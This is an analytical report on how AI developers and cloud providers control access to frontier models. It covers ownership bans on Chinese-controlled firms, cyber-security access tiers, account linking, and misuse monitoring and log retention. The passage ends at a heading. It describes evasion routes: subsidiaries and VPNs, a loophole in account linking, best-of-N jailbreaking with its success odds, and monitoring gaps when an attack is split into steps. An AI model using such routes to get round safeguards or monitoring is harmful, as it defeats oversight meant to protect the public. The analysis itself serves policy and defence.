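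OpenAI can answer that knowing who the customer is helps only if someone acts on it. Here the customer is a competitor that trains its own models, which ought to be a reason to monitor it more closely, but Microsoft reportedly doesn't apply closer monitoring to Chinese customers. Distillation is also harder to notice in a very large account, because the customer has a ready explanation for sending millions of requests. As Bloomberg points out, no supplier can completely prevent a customer from using a model's answers as training data. If suppliers can't rely on monitoring, choosing customers carefully matters more, and OpenAI would rather not sell to these customers at all. OpenAI also has more at stake than its reseller, since a successful copy would compete with its main product.

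Neither company has published the facts its argument depends on. OpenAI hasn't shown that any customer distilled its models through Azure, and Microsoft hasn't shown that its automated monitoring would catch a customer that did. For now, the contract lets Microsoft decide which customers to serve. By more closely monitoring large customers that train competing models, Microsoft could meet part of OpenAI's complaint without giving up that right. This would address the risk of distillation better than a rule based on nationality, because it would cover American competitors as well as Chinese ones.

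### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic has reserved this decision for itself. Its older rules mainly restricted location. The March 2024 terms for Claude on Google Cloud, for example, allowed a customer and its users to work only in countries and regions that Anthropic supported. China was not among them, but a Chinese company's subsidiary could comply by putting its staff in Singapore.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary cannot easily resist pressure on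 its parent. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for distillation.

The rule covers customers on third-party clouds, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* noted at the time. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*.

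The word "indirectly" makes the 50% rule harder to apply. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 80% of a software firm in Singapore, multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company a 48% economic interest in the software firm. Yet it can outvote the holding company's other owners, and the holding company can outvote the software firm's other owners. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership, but its broader language about control appears to cover the software firm. To discover the connection, someone would need the ownership records of two companies in two countries.

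Anthropic restated the rule in an update announced on 8 October 2026 and effective from 12 November. The restriction applies to organisations that are registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, and to those majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from such a region. Anthropic called the update a clarification, and the evidence supports that description. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November version of the supported-regions page with the one from May and found no difference. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* [Anthropic tightened Claude access rules for companies from Russia] (2026) instead presented the update as a new block that included cloud platforms.

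According to Meduza, the rules also exclude employees of a company registered in an unsupported region, even if they work in a region Anthropic supports. A programmer in Berlin who works for a Russian bank therefore can't use Claude for the bank. On a cloud platform, a German billing address wouldn't show that the employer is registered in Russia.

Anthropic said in July 2026 that it was the only frontier AI company restricting sales to Chinese-controlled companies outside China as well as inside it. If so, OpenAI's policy is narrower, and OpenAI may be willing to supply some foreign subsidiaries that Anthropic would refuse. The reports about ByteDance don't make clear how OpenAI treats such subsidiaries, so it is somewhat uncertain how far its policy differs from Microsoft's.

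### How companies reached Claude anyway

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) says that some used a foreign subsidiary's access to clouds including Azure. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the available summaries don't name the companies that used Azure or state how much they bought.

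The summaries do give more detail about Ant and ByteDance. According to the newspaper's sources, Ant gave its employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance engineers used personal subscriptions through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and the company reimbursed them. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* attributes the ByteDance details to five of its employees and says that the company did not itself facilitate the access.

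These practices broke Anthropic's terms but, according to the Free Press Journal, not US or Chinese law, so Anthropic had to enforce the rule itself. It replied that it continuously updated its detection systems and worked with partners to identify and ban accounts that violated its policies. It had also begun to monitor signs such as the time zone of a user's computer, and to pursue relays that resell access through overseas accounts.

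Microsoft did not offer Claude in China, according to Ford and Hawkins. But a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could have used genuine documents to meet Microsoft's published June 2026 conditions on subscription type and billing location.

Microsoft might spot some of these subsidiaries more easily than Anthropic could, because it already sells to several large Chinese groups and may know which foreign accounts belong to them. But it would lose a sale each time it reported a subsidiary, and it would be enforcing a stricter policy for Claude than for OpenAI's models. The published material does not show whether Anthropic's contract requires Microsoft to look for these subsidiaries.

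Enforcement has also been uneven where Anthropic controls the account. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users who had gone through identity checks with Chinese passports. Some said Anthropic had closed their accounts, including one who said they had passed a check on 31 October but failed a second review on 12 November. Others said they could still use Claude. These are users' own descriptions, and Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

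One difficulty is that a passport records citizenship, which is not among the grounds for exclusion that Meduza lists. Under those rules, a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company is eligible, but a French citizen who works for a Chinese company's Paris office is not. Anthropic would need to know each person's location and employer to tell them apart. For a company on Azure, Anthropic would need its parent company's name, which Microsoft could request when the company first subscribes.

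## Do a developer's restricted access tiers work on other companies' clouds?

Anthropic's restricted tiers for cybersecurity now work on most of the clouds that sell Claude. A security team using Claude on Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud applies to Anthropic, and Anthropic's decision takes effect in the team's cloud account. The exception is Amazon Bedrock, where only customers with a special exemption could use the tiers in December 2026. OpenAI also decides who may use its cybersecurity models on Bedrock, but it has published no way for customers to use that approval on Azure.

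### What Anthropic's tiers unlock

Developers restrict security work because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, automatic filters on those models blocked two kinds of request in July 2026. Some, such as requests to write ransomware, are almost always malicious, and applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program could not get that block lifted. Others, such as requests to exploit a vulnerability, also have legitimate uses, and security professionals could apply to the free programme for permission to make them.

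The programme had a single level of access at the time. In an update dated 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

- Defense Access is for work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals and organisations can both apply.
- Red Team Access is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Only organisations can apply, and each can have up to 75 approved users.
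- Specialized Access is for high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids and the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and allows up to 25 users.

All three tiers include recent Opus and Sonnet models and the Mythos models, which are not open to ordinary customers. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber filters. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It also leaves its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, unchanged, so joining would not help a vaccine laboratory with research that the biology filters block.

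Anthropic can refuse an applicant for reasons other than identity. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists several, including the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give them access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic's concern about compelled access resembles its reason for barring Chinese-controlled companies, but here it judges each case instead of applying a 50% ownership test. A bank could therefore be eligible to buy Claude and still be refused a tier.

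### How the programme spread to the clouds

| Route | July 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | One level | Three tiers | Three tiers, depending on the plan |
| Microsoft Foundry | One level | Three tiers | Three tiers |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform, called Vertex AI in July | Not available | Three tiers | Three tiers |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Not listed | Three tiers | Three tiers |
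| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Not listed | Three tiers | Three tiers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not available | Only with an exemption | Only with an exemption |

Anthropic didn't explain in July why Foundry came first. One likely reason is that it operates Claude on Foundry and could change its own filters there, but needed the cloud companies to make the change on Bedrock and Vertex AI.

The exemption on Bedrock is from Anthropic's data retention rules. It matters because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flagged requests that Anthropic requires by default. Anthropic plans to admit more Bedrock customers through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will keep the retained data in cloud storage they control. This arrangement was not generally available by early December.

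The application process also improved. In July, Foundry customers entered their Azure subscription and directory numbers on a form, and the published procedure had no step to confirm that the account belonged to the applicant. Since October, Anthropic has required applicants to prove that the account is theirs.

### Linking a cloud account

Anthropic approves an organisation, but requests on a cloud come from an account that the cloud company issued. Account linking connects the two. As of December, it works like this:

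1. Someone at the organisation creates an Anthropic account, which is free and needs no payment details, and signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal.
2. They enter the 12-digit number of their AWS account, the ID of their Google Cloud project, or the IDs of their Azure subscription and directory.
3. They prove that they control it. On AWS, they create a "verification role", a set of permissions inside the account, using a link or command from the portal. On Google Cloud and Azure, they run commands that the portal displays. An Azure customer must already have deployed a Claude model.
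4. Once Anthropic has verified the link, they submit one application for the whole organisation.
5. If Anthropic approves it, an administrator returns to the portal and turns on the tier for the linked account.

The third step works because only an account administrator can make the change. Website owners prove control of a domain in a similar way, by adding a line to its settings.

An approved organisation can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects, but the published steps don't include a check that they all belong to it. If an employee of an approved company asked a friend at a start-up to run the command, the start-up's account could appear among the company's linked accounts, though using it this way would break the programme's rules. AWS or Google could catch this by comparing the name on the bill with the approved organisation's name, but Anthropic may not have the billing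 name.

Under the published procedure, Anthropic decides whether a customer qualifies for a tier, and Amazon, Google or Microsoft only carries out that decision. How much the cloud has to do depends on who runs the model. On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the cloud must apply Anthropic's decision to the right account. On Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model itself and mainly needs the cloud to identify the account reliably.

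Anthropic's decisions about access may not take effect immediately on Bedrock. In October, it warned customers there that changes could take some time to reach their accounts. It didn't say whether the delay also applied to withdrawing access. If it did, a customer caught misusing a tier could keep it for a while after Anthropic had decided to remove it.

Anthropic has also changed how a tier takes effect after approval. In October, the tier applied automatically to every workspace in a linked account on Foundry and both Claude Platform services. By December, Anthropic's main instructions included a step for an administrator to turn it on. This is a better default because a large company may not want weaker filters on every workspace in an account it has linked.

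### When Mythos becomes available

Anthropic provides access to Mythos on a cloud about five business days after a customer is approved for a tier. A customer with a committed contract, which promises Anthropic a certain amount of business, must also complete a short form and accept a private offer in the cloud's marketplace. Anthropic explained in October that the form ties the cloud account to the contract and the offer applies the negotiated discount, so these steps are about billing. Anthropic gives no reason for the general five-day delay.

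The available versions also differ between Bedrock's endpoints. Anthropic says Bedrock serves Mythos 5.2 only on `bedrock-runtime`, and it lists Mythos 5 and 5.1 for `bedrock-mantle`. An approved customer that wants the newest version may have to switch endpoints.

An independent researcher with a Pro subscription can show Anthropic a passport, get Defense Access and use Mythos by buying usage credits. Anthropic aims to decide such applications in two days. But a large company that has used AWS for ten years cannot get Mythos on Bedrock through the programme unless it has the exemption.

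### A bank's red team applies

A hypothetical European bank employs ten people to attack its own systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. They want Claude to write working exploits for flaws in the bank's website, so they need Red Team Access. To test the network that moves money between banks, they would probably need Specialized Access and a review involving the US government.

The bank must provide much the same evidence whichever cloud it uses:

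- its legal name, address and business registration number
- a government identity document from the employee who applies, and possibly a live selfie
- proof of an established security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid scheme for reporting bugs that has run for at least a year
- the red team's name, leader and approximate size
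- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- evidence of the team's skill, which can be professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

If it applies as an operator of critical infrastructure, it must also show its listing in the register for its sector.

The bank must also attest to several security controls, including background checks on staff, bank-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, and a sign-in method that a fake website cannot capture. Anthropic has only the bank's word for these controls, but it asks applicants to support the rest of their evidence with sources it can check independently, such as a public register. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Bedrock's ordinary form for Claude requires no such evidence.

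The published requirements for Red Team Access, like Anthropic's ordinary checks, do not include the names of the applicant's owners. Anthropic may ask for more during its review, but a company with a real security team and a valid certificate could meet every published requirement without disclosing its parent company.

The bank's next step depends on how it buys Claude. If it buys directly, an administrator assigns the tier to a separate workspace and adds only the people who need it. Anthropic's Console, its website for API customers, counts these users and every administrator towards the limit of 75. If the bank exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the tier until it removes someone. The bank must also turn off ordinary API keys in that workspace, which makes a stolen key much less dangerous.

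On Foundry, the bank deploys a Claude model, links its Azure subscription, and turns on the tier after approval. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar user counter for cloud accounts, so the bank may have to enforce the limit through its own Azure permissions. Anthropic advises organisations to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. If the bank linked a subscription that also ran its customer-service chatbot, the chatbot might get the relaxed filters too. Using a tier to serve customers requires separate approval.

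On Google's Agent Platform, the bank must also accept an Advanced AI Safety Addendum for the model and then turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses. It must repeat the setup for every Google Cloud project in which it wants the tier.

The bank's choice is harder on AWS. Without the exemption, it can't use the tier on Bedrock, however good its application is. It could use Claude Platform on AWS instead and still pay through AWS, but Anthropic would then process its prompts. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep Anthropic from seeing descriptions of its unfixed flaws might not accept that. If the bank has the exemption, it links its Claude Platform on AWS account and then its Bedrock account.

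Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks, so the bank might have Mythos on its cloud after about three weeks. But in December, Anthropic said that reviews were taking longer because of high demand. If the bank already qualified for Defense Access, it would get that tier while it waited. Its team could then confirm that a flaw was real, but Claude would probably still refuse to develop an exploit.

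Approval carries over from one cloud account to another. If the bank later moves some of its testing from Azure to Google Cloud, it can link the new project to the same Anthropic organisation without applying again, though it must still complete Google's steps.

The bank's approval does not carry over to its other Anthropic organisations. A company's accounts for the Claude apps and for the API count as separate organisations, and each needs its own application. Outside testers also need their own approval, so the bank can't share its access with a penetration testing firm it hires. Anthropic's published instructions include no way for AWS to vouch for the bank, even if AWS has visited its offices and checked its accounts.

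A refusal by Anthropic also applies across the clouds, because Anthropic reviews the application on every route. The hypothetical firm that turned to Bedrock after Anthropic refused to sell to it directly might still be able to buy an ordinary Claude model there, but it could not get Red Team Access that way. A firm refused Red Team Access can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if the firm's circumstances have changed or it has stronger evidence.

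### OpenAI's tiers on Bedrock

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now also calls Daybreak Access. Banks were among its first participants. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase among the organisations that had signed up.

In August OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defensive work. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained to carry out more of the requests its other models refuse.

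This training makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests, and they are the kind that models usually refuse, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday security work. But Daybreak Blue would be almost useless to the bank's red team for such requests.

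OpenAI made both tiers available on Bedrock soon after introducing them, and announced this on 11 August in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (OpenAI, 2026). According to AWS (2026), customers first enrol with OpenAI, either by contacting it or by asking their own AWS account team for guidance. After OpenAI approves them, they ask the AWS account team for access on Bedrock. OpenAI can offer both tiers there without an exemption like Anthropic's, partly because it accepts AWS's automated processing of flagged traffic.

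An AWS team therefore handles the second stage, whereas Anthropic's customers link their own accounts through a portal. Neither AWS nor OpenAI explains how AWS confirms that OpenAI has approved the customer. The account team may know the customer well and notice if a request comes from the wrong account. But the process depends on staff passing on the right account details, and it may be slow for customers without a regular contact at AWS.

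A customer on Bedrock must also accept a Bedrock version of OpenAI's services agreement and an addendum for the programme. These terms appear in English on the Telugu version of OpenAI's application page for the programme. Under the addendum, false information on the application is a material breach. OpenAI can demand more documents at any time and suspend access without a refund. The customer must also cover third-party claims that result from misuse of its approved credentials, without the usual limit on its liability.

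OpenAI can clearly ask customers in this programme for proof of identity, whereas it was unclear whether it could ask ordinary customers of its models on Bedrock. Applicants also have a government identity document checked after they submit the form. OpenAI has these stronger powers because of the programme's terms, not because it is the seller of record, although AWS's *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, the marketplace listing for GPT-5.6 Cyber, does name it as the seller.

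The terms don't fit Bedrock perfectly. They forbid the customer to share its approved credentials, defined as an OpenAI organisation ID, API keys and specific user IDs. A Bedrock customer signs in with AWS credentials, and the definition doesn't mention an AWS account number. The terms still forbid the customer to give third parties access to the models' capabilities, but a rule that named the AWS account would be easier to enforce.

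The tiers also work differently on Bedrock. A customer who buys directly from OpenAI enables Daybreak for particular users or projects and can then turn it on for each request. On Bedrock, as of late November 2026, each of the two tiers is a separately named model, according to OpenAI. Daybreak Blue gives access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red to GPT-5.6 Cyber. AWS can enforce the tiers by controlling which accounts may call each model.

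Because of this simple method, Bedrock offers fewer access options than OpenAI's own service. A directly approved customer with Daybreak Red can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and can apply separately for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI lists no Bedrock equivalent for any of these options. Amazon has sold GPT-6 Astra to all Bedrock customers since 8 September, but apparently with the model's standard safeguards (Amazon, 2026).

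Sign-in security may also be looser on other companies' clouds. To use GPT-6 Cyber directly, a customer must send requests from network addresses on an approved list. AWS's *Daybreak Red* tells GPT-5.6 Cyber customers to generate a long-term API key, although they can also control access through AWS's permission system. OpenAI classes GPT-6 Cyber as more dangerous, so some difference is reasonable. But a long-term key to a model that completes 95% of such requests would be valuable to a thief, and Anthropic's Console does not allow long-term keys for Red Team Access.

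OpenAI's approval is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that approval for Daybreak Blue covers only the authorised person or service, organisation, project, model and "product surface". One application covers both the API and ChatGPT, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it covers Bedrock, so the bank would need to tell OpenAI in advance that it wanted to use Bedrock.

### OpenAI's tiers on Azure

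On Azure, Microsoft itself decides which customers may loosen the safeguards around OpenAI's models. OpenAI's November guide to Daybreak explains how to use it on Bedrock but doesn't mention Azure. Microsoft could have private arrangements with some customers, but there is no published way for a bank to apply an OpenAI approval to an Azure subscription.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models*, Microsoft's security staff will get access to OpenAI's most capable models for Microsoft's own security work. The article doesn't describe any access for Azure customers.

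Microsoft can relax filters, but that could not replace Daybreak Red. Even if the bank persuaded Microsoft to switch off every filter around GPT-5.6 Sol, the model would still refuse most requests for advanced exploits because of its training. OpenAI's test of Daybreak Blue, which also removes the outer filters, gives an idea of the result. The model completed only 2.0% of the requests. The red team would need GPT-5.6 Cyber, which neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has announced for Azure.

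OpenAI and Microsoft chose the first customers for GPT-6 Astra separately when it launched in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would first offer the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak Access. Microsoft began the same day with participants in its own Limited Access Program. Neither company explained whether an organisation approved by one would qualify with the other.

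The difference didn't last long for the standard model. Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an announcement the company revised on 14 September, describes the model as generally available to all Foundry customers. A bank can now buy the standard version on Azure or Bedrock without joining Daybreak, but it needs OpenAI's approval to get the behaviour its red team wants, and for the newest models it also needs a direct account.

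| Model and behaviour | Direct from OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer refusals | Daybreak Blue or Red | Daybreak Blue | No published Daybreak route; Microsoft decides on filter changes |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Daybreak Red | Daybreak Red, then access through AWS | No published route |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard safeguards | Available without Daybreak | All customers since 8 September | All customers by 14 September |
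| GPT-6 Astra, fewer refusals | Organisation needs Daybreak Red | No published route | No published Daybreak route; Microsoft decides on filter changes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red and separate approval | No published route | No published route |

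## Who can detect and stop misuse when the cloud runs the model?

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS monitors Claude for misuse and can suspend the customer. Anthropic doesn't see the text. On Google Cloud, Google and Anthropic can both examine requests to the most capable Claude models. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models and Anthropic monitors Claude. The rules for Claude changed several times during 2026, largely because Anthropic wanted more monitoring of its newest models than many businesses would accept.

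### What a sign-up check misses

No sign-up check can catch stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) reports that some recent attempts to misuse AI models involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from business customers.

A customer's purpose can change too, as with the retail group whose form described only a chatbot. An honest company can also employ a dishonest person. One of the hypothetical bank's ten approved testers could use Claude to attack a competitor's website instead of the bank's own. The bank is genuine and its access tier is correct, so only the requests could reveal the target.

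A developer's first defence is an automatic filter that checks each request as it arrives. This works poorly against someone who keeps trying. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 passes is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Anyone who saw all 300 together would recognise the attack, but a system that discards each request after checking it can't compare it with earlier ones. Espionage and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot, because each step may look ordinary.

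Many businesses had chosen zero data retention, under which the provider processes a prompt and its answer without storing either. Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period on every platform for the Mythos models and for Fable, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's staff can't normally read the stored text. If an automatic system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

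### How Bedrock's monitoring changed

Zero operator access keeps Anthropic's staff off the servers that run Claude on Bedrock. It doesn't prevent AWS from storing and examining the text, so the amount of monitoring depends on AWS's own rules.

The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system. AWS didn't store prompts or answers, and nobody read them. AWS could give model developers anonymised statistics from its filters. These might have shown Anthropic that a certain kind of misuse was increasing, but not which customer was responsible.

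Before Fable 5 was released in June, customers' prompts and answers stayed inside AWS with every model on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explained that customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send this text to Anthropic, which would keep it for 30 days and could have staff review it. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that "the broker is now a passthrough" and objected that Bedrock had lost its neutrality.

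AWS later dropped this arrangement. By early September it had removed the wording about transferring content to Anthropic, according to *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention* as of late November, AWS staff do any human review inside AWS, and Anthropic receives none of the text. AWS says it doesn't share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it sent Anthropic any under the June rule.

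Customers must choose a setting called `aws_review` before they can use Fable, and AWS rejects their requests if they haven't. The setting doesn't affect every model in the account, however. In November, AWS treated three groups of models differently:

- For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, it kept all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff could read flagged ones.
- For OpenAI's proprietary models, it kept only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and analysed it automatically.
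- For Claude Opus 4.8, it kept nothing, whatever setting the customer had chosen.

Suppose an attacker splits a job into 50 steps and no filter flags any of them. AWS could still find the pattern later if the attacker used Fable, but it would have no text to search if the attacker used an OpenAI model or Opus 4.8.

### Why exempt customers can use the cyber tiers on Bedrock

Anthropic's cyber tiers have the weakest filters on Bedrock. Anthropic opens them only to customers who are exempt from data retention, so nobody keeps those customers' text.

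Bedrock lacks human review, but Anthropic doesn't require it for exempt organisations. It relies on what it knows about these organisations rather than on monitoring their requests. That may be reasonable for a large bank with a good security department, but it gives Anthropic little protection against a stolen credential or a dishonest employee.

Anthropic's description of Bedrock doesn't fully match AWS's statement that its staff can review flagged Fable traffic. One likely reason is that AWS's published review process covers only the Fable models, while the cyber programme uses Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic may also want its own staff to review the traffic. Neither company has explained the difference.

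The exemption goes to organisations eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned alternative to ordinary retention. The full criteria aren't public. Completing the application form doesn't guarantee access, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page.

### Keeping the logs with the customer

Businesses had good reasons to resist the June rule. It had kept banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the new models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Many of these businesses work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports. If a new supplier stores such data, they may have to notify all their customers and amend contracts. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reports that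 even Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. A month of a bank's prompts would also be a valuable target for thieves, especially if the prompts described flaws the bank had not yet fixed.

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers and the three large cloud companies. It is meant to work like this:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 storage area, and can encrypt them with its own keys.
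2. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials.
3. The systems send any alert to the customer, whose own staff investigate it. No Anthropic employee has to read the text.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage. The customer also has to find people to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

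This design should work well against stolen credentials. The victim receives the alert, can cancel the key immediately, and knows better than Anthropic or AWS whether its staff sent the requests. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic hasn't said whether it would also receive a signal, or what it would do if a customer ignored one. It argues that good detection has to compare activity across accounts, but it hasn't explained whether its systems could link the parts of an attack that used stolen accounts at several companies, each with separate storage.

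In August, OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer can again keep the data on infrastructure it controls, but OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI would therefore know that something was wrong even if the customer did nothing. The signal reveals a little about the customer's activity, but this seems a small loss of privacy for a warning that a dishonest customer can't suppress.

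Anthropic had hoped to make its own scheme broadly available in the autumn, but it wasn't generally available by early December. In the meantime, eligible organisations have zero data retention. In the November version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promises this to eligible Bedrock customers until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to retain all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis. AWS describes customer-controlled storage as a plan, so it might have to hold the data itself if that storage isn't ready in time.

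### Sharing data with Anthropic on Google Cloud

Google gives Anthropic much more information than AWS does. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which the hypothetical bank had to accept for its cyber tier, also covers all use of Fable and Mythos on Google's Agent Platform. It instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and Google can examine them with automated tools and, where necessary, have authorised staff read them. A partner that resells one of these models must put equivalent obligations in its customer's contract and let Google enforce them.

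The customer must also turn on the data sharing that the bank needed. A company that uses two versions of Fable in both the US and the EU would do this four times, once for each model in each location. In its July instructions, Google Cloud said it would share the logged text in real time with the developer's trust and safety team, in a "tamper-proof manner".

The customer can turn sharing off again with a similar command. Google describes sharing as Anthropic's requirement, but doesn't say whether Fable stops working when the customer turns sharing off. Some companies put a security boundary around their Google projects to keep data from leaving. Google blocks sharing from these projects by default, and the customer has to file a support case to allow it.

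Anthropic, however, says that data retained on this route stays in Google Cloud. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the text on Google's servers, but neither company confirms this.

In August, Google Cloud named only itself as analysing the logged data. By late November, it said that both it and the developers used automated tools to investigate. By then, its list of models under the addendum also included OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. The July data-sharing instructions covered only Anthropic, so it is unclear what OpenAI receives.

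Customers can avoid this monitoring if the developer approves zero data retention for their project. The addendum doesn't cover ordinary use of Opus and Sonnet. Under its standard monitoring, Google can log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts customers with a master agreement. The November description applies this process to Google's own models and doesn't make clear what covers ordinary Claude traffic.

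### Microsoft's two systems

Microsoft doesn't make customers' prompts or answers available to OpenAI. According to Microsoft's documentation from May 2026, OpenAI's models on Azure don't interact with any service that OpenAI runs. OpenAI's complaints about distillation are harder to settle as a result, because unless OpenAI has a private arrangement, it can't search ByteDance's Azure traffic for evidence and has to depend on Microsoft's monitoring.

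Microsoft's filters score prompts and answers for harmful content, and another system looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. By default, an AI model reviews a sample of what these systems find, without storing it. If that review is inconclusive, a Microsoft employee may read the text, but only with a manager's approval and on a secure workstation. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers work there too.

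If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, according to a copy of Microsoft's monitoring guide from April. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer fails to do so, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

If Microsoft approves a customer's application to modify abuse monitoring, it stops storing the customer's text for human review, although automated review may continue. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. If the automated system later finds signs of severe abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. The criteria for approval can be stricter for some advanced models. It isn't public whether ByteDance, which has a dedicated Microsoft team, has this exemption.

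On Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic operates the Claude service. Customers can choose to run some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Azure's servers. In that case, Anthropic stores flagged text on Azure for its own reviewers and keeps filter scores and identifiers on its systems outside Azure. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. In April, Microsoft said it would give Anthropic each customer's contact information and usage volume, so Anthropic can contact Foundry customers even though their accounts are with Microsoft.

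Many European businesses can't accept this arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry. Customers could get a Swedish address for the service, but their requests could still go to servers elsewhere. In late November, Foundry customers could keep Claude's processing within a single region only by choosing the US.

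These customers may not be asking for less monitoring. Microsoft already processes requests to OpenAI's models within the EU and has European staff review them, so a provider can respect data residency and still look for misuse. European hosting would not remove every concern, since American authorities can demand data that US companies hold abroad. But it would meet a common compliance requirement and weaken safety much less than discarding the data would.

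### One flagged request

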